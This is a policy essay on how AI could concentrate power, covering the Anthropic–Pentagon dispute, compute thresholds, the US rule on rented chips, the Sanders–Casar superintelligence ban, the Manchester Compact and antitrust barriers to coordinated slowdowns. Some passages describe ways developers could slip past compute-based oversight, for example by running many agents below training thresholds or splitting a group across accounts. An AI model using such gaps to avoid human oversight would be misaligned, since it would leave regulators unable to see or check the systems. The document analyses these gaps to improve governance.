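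Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine are more worried about what the owners would do if they remained in charge. Their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) compares AI with oil. Some oil-rich states neglect their people because the government's money comes from oil and doesn't depend on a healthy, educated workforce. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies that get their income from AI would likewise have less reason to invest in people.

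Political scientists disagree about how much oil weakens democracy. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway stayed democratic after finding oil, probably because it already had strong institutions. Many leading AI countries also have strong institutions, but AI could replace far more workers than oil did.

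Governments are also far from depending on AI for their revenue. The US federal government takes in about $5 trillion a year, more than 80 per cent of it from taxes on personal income and payrolls. OpenAI and Anthropic have a combined annualised revenue of about $105 billion, so even if the government took all of it, that would equal only 2 per cent of federal revenue.

Political influence doesn't depend only on economic value. Retired people do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. 80,000 Hours replies that elections might matter less if AI changed the world quickly between them, or if misinformation and lobbying distorted the vote. Neither would make voters powerless at once, so they could still remove the government if they noticed what was happening early enough.

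### What counts as extreme concentration?

80,000 Hours describes the extreme case as a handful of people making all the important decisions about the future. Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for such a case in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, meaning the ability to get the outcomes they want even when others resist. That actor or group must use the power to severely disempower most people. The new order must also sustain itself so well that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

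By this definition, a company that dominates a market for ten years would not count, and neither would a government that used AI to rig one election but lost the next. Power becomes permanent only if the usual ways of ending it fail. Stead and Hobbs point out that leaders have always depended on generals, ministers or board members who could remove them, and that AI could do those people's jobs. Death also ends a leader's rule, but AI systems could go on enforcing the leader's values afterward.

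Three outcomes could meet the definition. A government could dominate its own citizens, which is the main fear behind the work on coups and the intelligence curse. One country could dominate the others, or companies could dominate governments.

80,000 Hours considers whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose it starts with a quarter of world output, so that it produces a third as much as everyone else combined. To reach 99 per cent, it would have to produce 99 times as much as everyone else, so the ratio would have to rise 297-fold. If the country grows at a rate g each year and the others grow at 3 per cent, this takes

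ln 297 / ln((1 + g)/1.03) years.

| Leader's annual growth | Years to reach half of world output | Years to reach 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57 | 296 |
| 10% | 17 | 87 |
| 30% | 5 | 24 |
| 100% | 2 | 9 |

China grew at close to 10 per cent a year for about three decades, and no large economy has grown much faster for that long. To outgrow the world within a generation, the leader in AI would therefore need unprecedented growth, and it would also have to stop its technology from spreading. Chinese developers have kept up despite having far fewer chips, which suggests that stopping the spread would be difficult.

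A country might not need such a large share of the economy if AI gave it a decisive military advantage. Stead and Hobbs raise the possibility that AI could neutralise other countries' deterrents. An attacker would have to find or disable nearly all of a nuclear power's weapons before anyone could launch them, and a failed attempt could be catastrophic for both sides.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

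Companies can dominate a government only if the government can't make them obey. Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over this in 2025 and 2026, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in detail.

Anthropic had a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions on military use of Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare and argued that existing laws did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

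On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the threats were inconsistent, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

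Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic received formal notice of its designation on 4 March. That morning, a senior Pentagon official emailed new contract language to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

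Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down one designation, and Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. But Hegseth had also designated the company under a second law, and an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one on 25 September.

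Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes how the judges disagreed over the second law, which covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this applies even to a company with good intentions. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought it required deliberate subversion and deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking designation.

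On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

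### Who compelled whom?

Anthropic did not accept the clause, and the government did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. But the government did the company a great deal of damage. The $200 million agreement was worth about 1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the start of 2026, so Anthropic could afford to lose it. Its main fear was losing its other customers, and it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars.

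The government's case also rests on a worry about concentrated power. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions, although no voter had elected its executives. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the military can't plan properly if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system. But a government that is allowed to punish any supplier for saying no removes one of the checks on its own use of AI, so the dispute can support fears of government power as well as corporate power.

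The evidence before Lin suggests that Anthropic had less power over Claude than Hegseth implied in his accusation. Once the company had delivered a model, it could not see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Its restrictions existed only in the contract. The appeals court reasoned that the Pentagon still depends on Anthropic because it needs new versions and Anthropic decides how to train them. The majority wrote that the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A government with its own copy of a model and enough chips can keep running it without the developer, but the copy soon falls behind newer versions.

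Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for how AI could concentrate power. The dispute is better evidence about governments than about companies. In 2026 the US government could still damage a leading developer without losing access to good AI, because it had other suppliers. The government might have much less freedom to do this if one company had a long lead and provided a large share of the country's tax revenue.

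### Rivals and staff

Rivalry among developers makes it hard for any one of them to dominate a government, but it also makes it easy for the government to replace a company that refuses its demands. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) describes how OpenAI hoped to enforce limits similar to Anthropic's by keeping its models in the cloud and out of weapons, and by having researchers with security clearances track how the military used them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and xAI, and later Google, agreed to let the military use their models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic could not force a compromise alone, but the four companies might have done so if they had all insisted on the same limits.

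Many Google and OpenAI employees tried to support Anthropic. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand urged their employers to resist the Pentagon's demands. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 30, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

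Google's managers went ahead with their own deal despite a protest letter from nearly 600 employees. Eight years earlier, thousands of employees had signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some had threatened to resign. Google then decided not to renew the contract. Current and former staff told Fortune that employees now have less of this kind of leverage.

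The change at Google fits the claim that refusal is becoming less effective, but it isn't good evidence that AI is the reason. Fewer people signed, and Google still needed its engineers in 2026. Its managers may have become more interested in military work and less worried that employees would leave.

Anthropic's partial victory in court supports those who expect existing laws to restrain the owners and users of AI. A judge overruled the president on several points, using ordinary constitutional rights and procurement rules. But her decision came six months after the ban, which is a long time in AI. A ruling also has no effect unless officials carry it out. If AI systems replaced those officials, the law would restrain a leader only if the systems also obeyed the courts.

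### More owners, more attackers

Spreading powerful AI more widely would make it harder for a few people to dominate, but would also help more people do harm. Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, lists "destructive chaos from weak actors" alongside concentrated power and loss of control to AI. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a single developer would have no competitors pushing it to neglect safety, and that terrorists would find it harder to make biological weapons if only one organisation had dangerous AI.

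If each person with access to an AI system had a one-in-a-million chance per year of trying to use it for mass murder, there would be about one attempt every 10,000 years with a hundred users and about a hundred attempts a year with a hundred million. Most would fail, because an attacker also needs materials, practical skill and luck. But even a very low success rate could be intolerable if one attack could kill millions.

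The calculation counts attempts but not the harm each could do. A government or company with millions of copies of the best AI could do far more damage than a lone attacker, and its victims might never be able to remove it from power. Wide access also helps defenders, though how much depends on the type of attack. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within days of finding it, but vaccinating a population against a new virus takes months.

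Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting AI to a few organisations. They argue that this would concentrate power and leave society exposed if one of those organisations failed. They would rather strengthen defences against attacks from any source. Their approach is convincing for current models and for threats that defenders can contain. It would be riskier for a model that could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, especially if the developer published its parameters and could not take them back.

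80,000 Hours suggests sharing the most capable systems widely when this is safe. When it isn't, developers could give access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. This would prevent a monopoly without giving everyone access. However, somebody would still have to choose the bodies, and a government that wanted more power could choose its allies.

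## Can control of hardware keep the owners of large AI systems in check?

Any rule about who may build or use the most capable AI systems needs a means of enforcement, and control of chips is one. A developer can hide its methods and copy a finished model in minutes, but it can't easily hide or move a data centre that uses a gigawatt of power. Compute governance means using control over chips and data centres to monitor, steer or stop AI developers.

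### Why regulators look to chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full statement of the case for governing AI through hardware. Large-scale AI takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Regulators can count the chips and calculations. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, but nobody can take back a published method. Because very few companies make the most advanced chips, a government can influence the whole industry through them.

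Most of this has held up. Epoch AI could estimate the size of Huawei's Horinger site from satellite images, though only roughly, and TSMC still makes nearly all the leading designers' chips. Withholding chips has been harder, because smugglers have brought some into China and Chinese companies have rented others abroad.

Sastry's group described many possible uses of this control. Governments could keep an international register of chips, require cloud companies to report large training runs, or subsidise chips for beneficial projects. More drastically, manufacturers could limit how many chips can be linked together, or build chips that someone can disable remotely. The group did not agree on which of these measures would be desirable, and some of the measures still needed basic research. Governments have so far relied mostly on reporting rules and export controls.

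### Thresholds on training

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Developers of these models must report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Neither law limits how large a model can be or how much computing power one company can own.

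Both thresholds are low by current standards. At the rental price used earlier for large training runs, 10^25 FLOP costs about $16 million and 10^26 about $160 million. Grok 4's training run was 50 times the European threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models above 10^26 by 2030, and thinks this is probably an undercount because developers publish less about models that are well behind the frontier.

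Regulators could raise the thresholds to keep up with the largest runs, but better training methods are a reason to lower them. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, four times the European threshold. Qwen 3.6 scores 16 points higher on Epoch AI's capability index but uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. Even if Alibaba had trained it on 100 trillion tokens, the training would have taken 6 × (3 × 10^9) × 10^14, or 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the threshold. Regulators using this threshold would therefore presume that the weaker model is risky but not the stronger one. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as its abilities or its number of users, but only after someone notices the model.

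A developer can count its training compute more easily than anyone else can check it. To find unknown models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI looked for test scores as good as those of models already known to be that large. That method would miss a model that its developer kept private.

### Ten thousand copies of one model

A threshold on training does not depend on how many copies of the model somebody runs. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. The model has 100 billion parameters and uses all of them for each token, so each token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP. An agent that writes 50 tokens per second therefore uses 10^13 FLOP per second. The company puts 10,000 of these agents to work on one problem for 88 hours, as OpenAI did with a different model on Navier–Stokes.

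| What a law might count | One agent | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Inference over 88 hours | 3 × 10^18 FLOP | 3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| H100s in use | 3 | 1,500 |

The last row assumes that 20 agents can share each set of three chips. Renting 1,500 H100s for 88 hours at $3.50 an hour each would cost about $460,000.

Counting inference as well as training would not close the gap. The whole project uses less than half a per cent as much computing as the training run did, which brings the total to only 9.03 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if the text that the agents read increased the computing needed for inference tenfold, the total would be about 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

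A company that can organise 10,000 agents probably uses a model trained with well over 10^25 FLOP, so the European duties already apply to it. But running 10,000 agents instead of one doesn't cross any further threshold. The developer might have tested the model only as a single agent, and *Aligning AI Teams* found that such tests did not let an operator predict how a team would behave.

### Counting inference, chips or abilities

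A separate threshold on inference would have to distinguish a group of agents from a popular chatbot. ByteDance's Doubao models process 180 trillion tokens a day. If each token took 2 × 10^11 FLOP, that would be 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP a day, over a thousand times what the 10,000 agents use in 88 hours. A threshold low enough to cover the agents would therefore also cover every successful chatbot.

A regulator or cloud company would need to measure how much inference goes into one joint task. To do that, it would have to know which agents were exchanging messages, and a developer could disguise the group by splitting it among several accounts. It would also have to look at what customers do with the chips they rent. Sastry and colleagues list monitoring that protects customers' privacy as a possible answer, but they also note that any such system could leak personal or commercial secrets.

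A threshold on the total compute a company owns or rents would be simpler. It would cover training and inference together, and a regulator could define it as a share of the world's capacity so that it didn't go out of date. At 1 per cent of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, the threshold would have been 160,000. All five leading developers used several times that. This kind of threshold addresses concentration of control best, because it applies to owners rather than individual models. But it would miss the 1,500 chips in the example unless the company had many more.

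Laws can also be based on what a system can do. Regulators then don't have to guess its abilities from the amount of compute, and the same rules can apply to a composite system as easily as to a single model. But a regulator can't measure an ability until somebody has built the system, and the result depends on the test. It seems most sensible to use the amount of compute to decide who gets tested and the results to decide what happens next, provided that developers test composite systems at about the size they intend to run.

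### The American rule on rented chips

The US government has moved from counting training compute to counting chips. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controlled some models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. On 19 November 2026, a new rule formally withdrew most of the 2025 rule and closed a gap in the restrictions on China.

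Until the US issued a new rule in 2026, Chinese companies could rent American chips in other countries instead of importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies getting round existing restrictions like this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

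"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, enough to train a model with roughly 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP in three months. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings.

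The rule is based on chips in use, so it applies to running many copies of a model as well as to training. The 10,000 agents in the example would need about twice the limit. Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January, so the limit could still change.

But the rule depends on the customer's nationality, so an American company can use a million chips for any purpose without a licence under this provision. The rule may strengthen the largest American owners, since Chinese companies make the best open-weight models and some of those companies depend on rented chips. So far, hardware controls have held back foreign rivals far more than they have restrained the companies with the most hardware.

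### A ban defined by ability

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would restrain those companies directly. They write in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that the bill would outlaw any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. A company that broke the law could be dissolved, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

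The bill's definition of superintelligence doesn't depend on training compute, so a group of agents could qualify even if none of its members did. Current models already match or exceed people at many tasks, so a court would have to decide how many tasks make a "broad range" under the bill.

The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that one is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors say today's models can automate research. On that reading, the bill would make existing models illegal, including those a company uses only internally. It would punish reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. The article is an opinion piece from a libertarian magazine, but its objection rests on the bill's wording. A narrower definition would need a measurable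 standard, such as how much faster a research team works with a model than without it.

Other critics accept part of the plan. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but he opposes a permanent ban that applies in only one country. Casar told reporters that some people in the industry also reject a compulsory pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such agreements US policy, but it would take effect even without them.

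Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before that Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it.

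### The Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to get governments to agree on principles first. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives its central principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's proposed elements.

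Burnham was responding partly to a letter from the AI Security Institute, which he read to the committee. Byrne (2026), one of the MPs who questioned him, published a transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. It includes the Institute's warning that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and has no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

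The compact is still a proposal, and the G20 has no means of enforcing it. The G20 works by consensus, so the US government could weaken the text or refuse to sign. President Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. The proposed elements also deal mainly with whether operators control their own systems. A company could keep people in charge, report every incident and pass every check while owning most of the world's AI computing power.

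### Who would control the regulator?

A body that could limit every large AI system would itself have enormous power. It could block one company's model and approve a rival's, or let a government run systems that it denied to everyone else. Sastry and colleagues count concentration of power among the main dangers of compute governance. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, using hardware controls only for risks that must be prevented in advance, and providing procedural safeguards for those affected.

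The Sanders and Casar bill illustrates the difficulty. Senator Bernie Sanders said in a statement that humanity's future can't be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". But the bill would give the power to approve or reject AI models to a cabinet department, whose head the president appoints and can dismiss. The administration that punished Anthropic for refusing its contract terms would have had that power over Anthropic's models.

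A regulator that can only stop systems is less dangerous than one that can also run them. A regulator without its own data centres couldn't use a banned model to plan a coup, although it could still favour an ally that had them. At the other extreme, a joint international AI project, which Sastry's group also describes, could end the race between its members but would put the most capable systems in one place, much as Good proposed in 1962.

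One possible solution is to divide authority, so that a very large training run could start only if several separate bodies approved it. Sastry and colleagues call this multiparty control. For example, there might be five such bodies, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of coming under the influence of people who would abuse its vote.

| Approvals needed out of five | Chance that abusers can approve a run by themselves | Chance that abusers can block every run |
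|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Corrupting one of the five bodies is enough to get a dangerous run approved if any one of them can give permission, or to block everyone else's runs if all five must agree. A majority rule keeps the chance of each below 1 per cent, but only if the bodies are independent. If one president appoints all five, the chance of abuse is close to 10 per cent under any of these rules. The bodies should therefore answer to different people, such as a legislature, a court and foreign governments.

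International inspectors could provide some of that independence. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks countries' declarations about nuclear material but doesn't own the material or decide how countries use it. An equivalent for AI could count chips and report violations without being able to run a model. Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", according to Roll Call. Inspectors would have a harder job with chips than with uranium, because each new generation of chips does more computing and better software lets the same chip do more.

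For now, weak regulators are a bigger problem than overly powerful ones. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that almost all the experts thought governments were failing to keep pace with AI, and that AI companies were already gaining power relative to the public sector. Giving a new agency sweeping powers quickly is therefore tempting but risky, because limits are much easier to write into the law that creates the agency than to add once it controls the industry.

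### Public computers, open models and disclosure

Governments could also give more people access to hardware. SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for California, though the state has to find the money to build it. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 chips of about the H100's generation. It could train a model using roughly 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in three months. Public computing on this scale improves outside scrutiny by letting independent researchers study fairly large models. It doesn't give the public anything close to the largest companies' power, since Colossus 2 has about 275 times the capacity of Isambard-AI.

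Open-weight models spread power more widely and need no new agency. However, the largest owners of chips can still run the most copies, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are released. Open-weight models also make hardware controls less useful, because a person who downloads a model does not need to train one and can run a few copies on very few chips.

Disclosure is cheaper than either and doesn't require the government to approve anything. It matters most for systems that companies use only internally, because customers and outside researchers never see them. SB 53 already requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use. A stronger law could require them to report how much compute goes to internal agents, how many work together and what they are allowed to do. This would cover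 the 10,000 copies that a training threshold misses. Inspectors would need to compare the reports with records of chips and power use, because a company might omit what it wants to hide. Disclosure alone doesn't stop anyone, but legislators and courts need it to respond to systems they wouldn't otherwise know about.

### When competitors agree to slow down

Antitrust law, which is meant to limit private economic power, lets regulators block mergers and investigate deals in which a cloud company invests in an AI developer and also rents it chips. Breaking up an existing company is harder. US law generally doesn't punish a company for becoming dominant through better products or by building more data centres, so a court would first have to find that the company had done something illegal.

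Antitrust law can also stand in the way of safety. Developers that would slow down only if their rivals did too would need an agreement, and US courts are very suspicious of agreements between competitors to restrict what they produce. Arguing that the agreement is for safety may not help. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous and said that only Congress could make that kind of exception.

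In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down AI amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported the suit in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one.

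The subscribers will need more than similar public statements, because companies may reach the same view separately and courts have long required evidence of an actual agreement. Companies are also generally free to lobby together for a law that would slow them all down. A company that pauses its own training for its own reasons, as OpenAI said it did in September, isn't making an agreement. Private promises to delay particular models would be much riskier. But even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because lawyers may advise companies to avoid any meeting that a plaintiff could later call a conspiracy.

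A broad exemption would also be dangerous, because the leading companies could use a safety agreement to protect their lead, for example by setting standards that only they could afford to meet. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could let companies share test methods, incident reports and warnings about security flaws while forbidding them to discuss prices or divide up customers. An agreement to delay training would be harder to fit into such guidance, because the delay is both the safety measure and the restriction on competition. If Congress wanted to allow such an agreement, it could authorise a pause for a fixed period, have an independent body supervise it, and let smaller developers challenge its terms in court.
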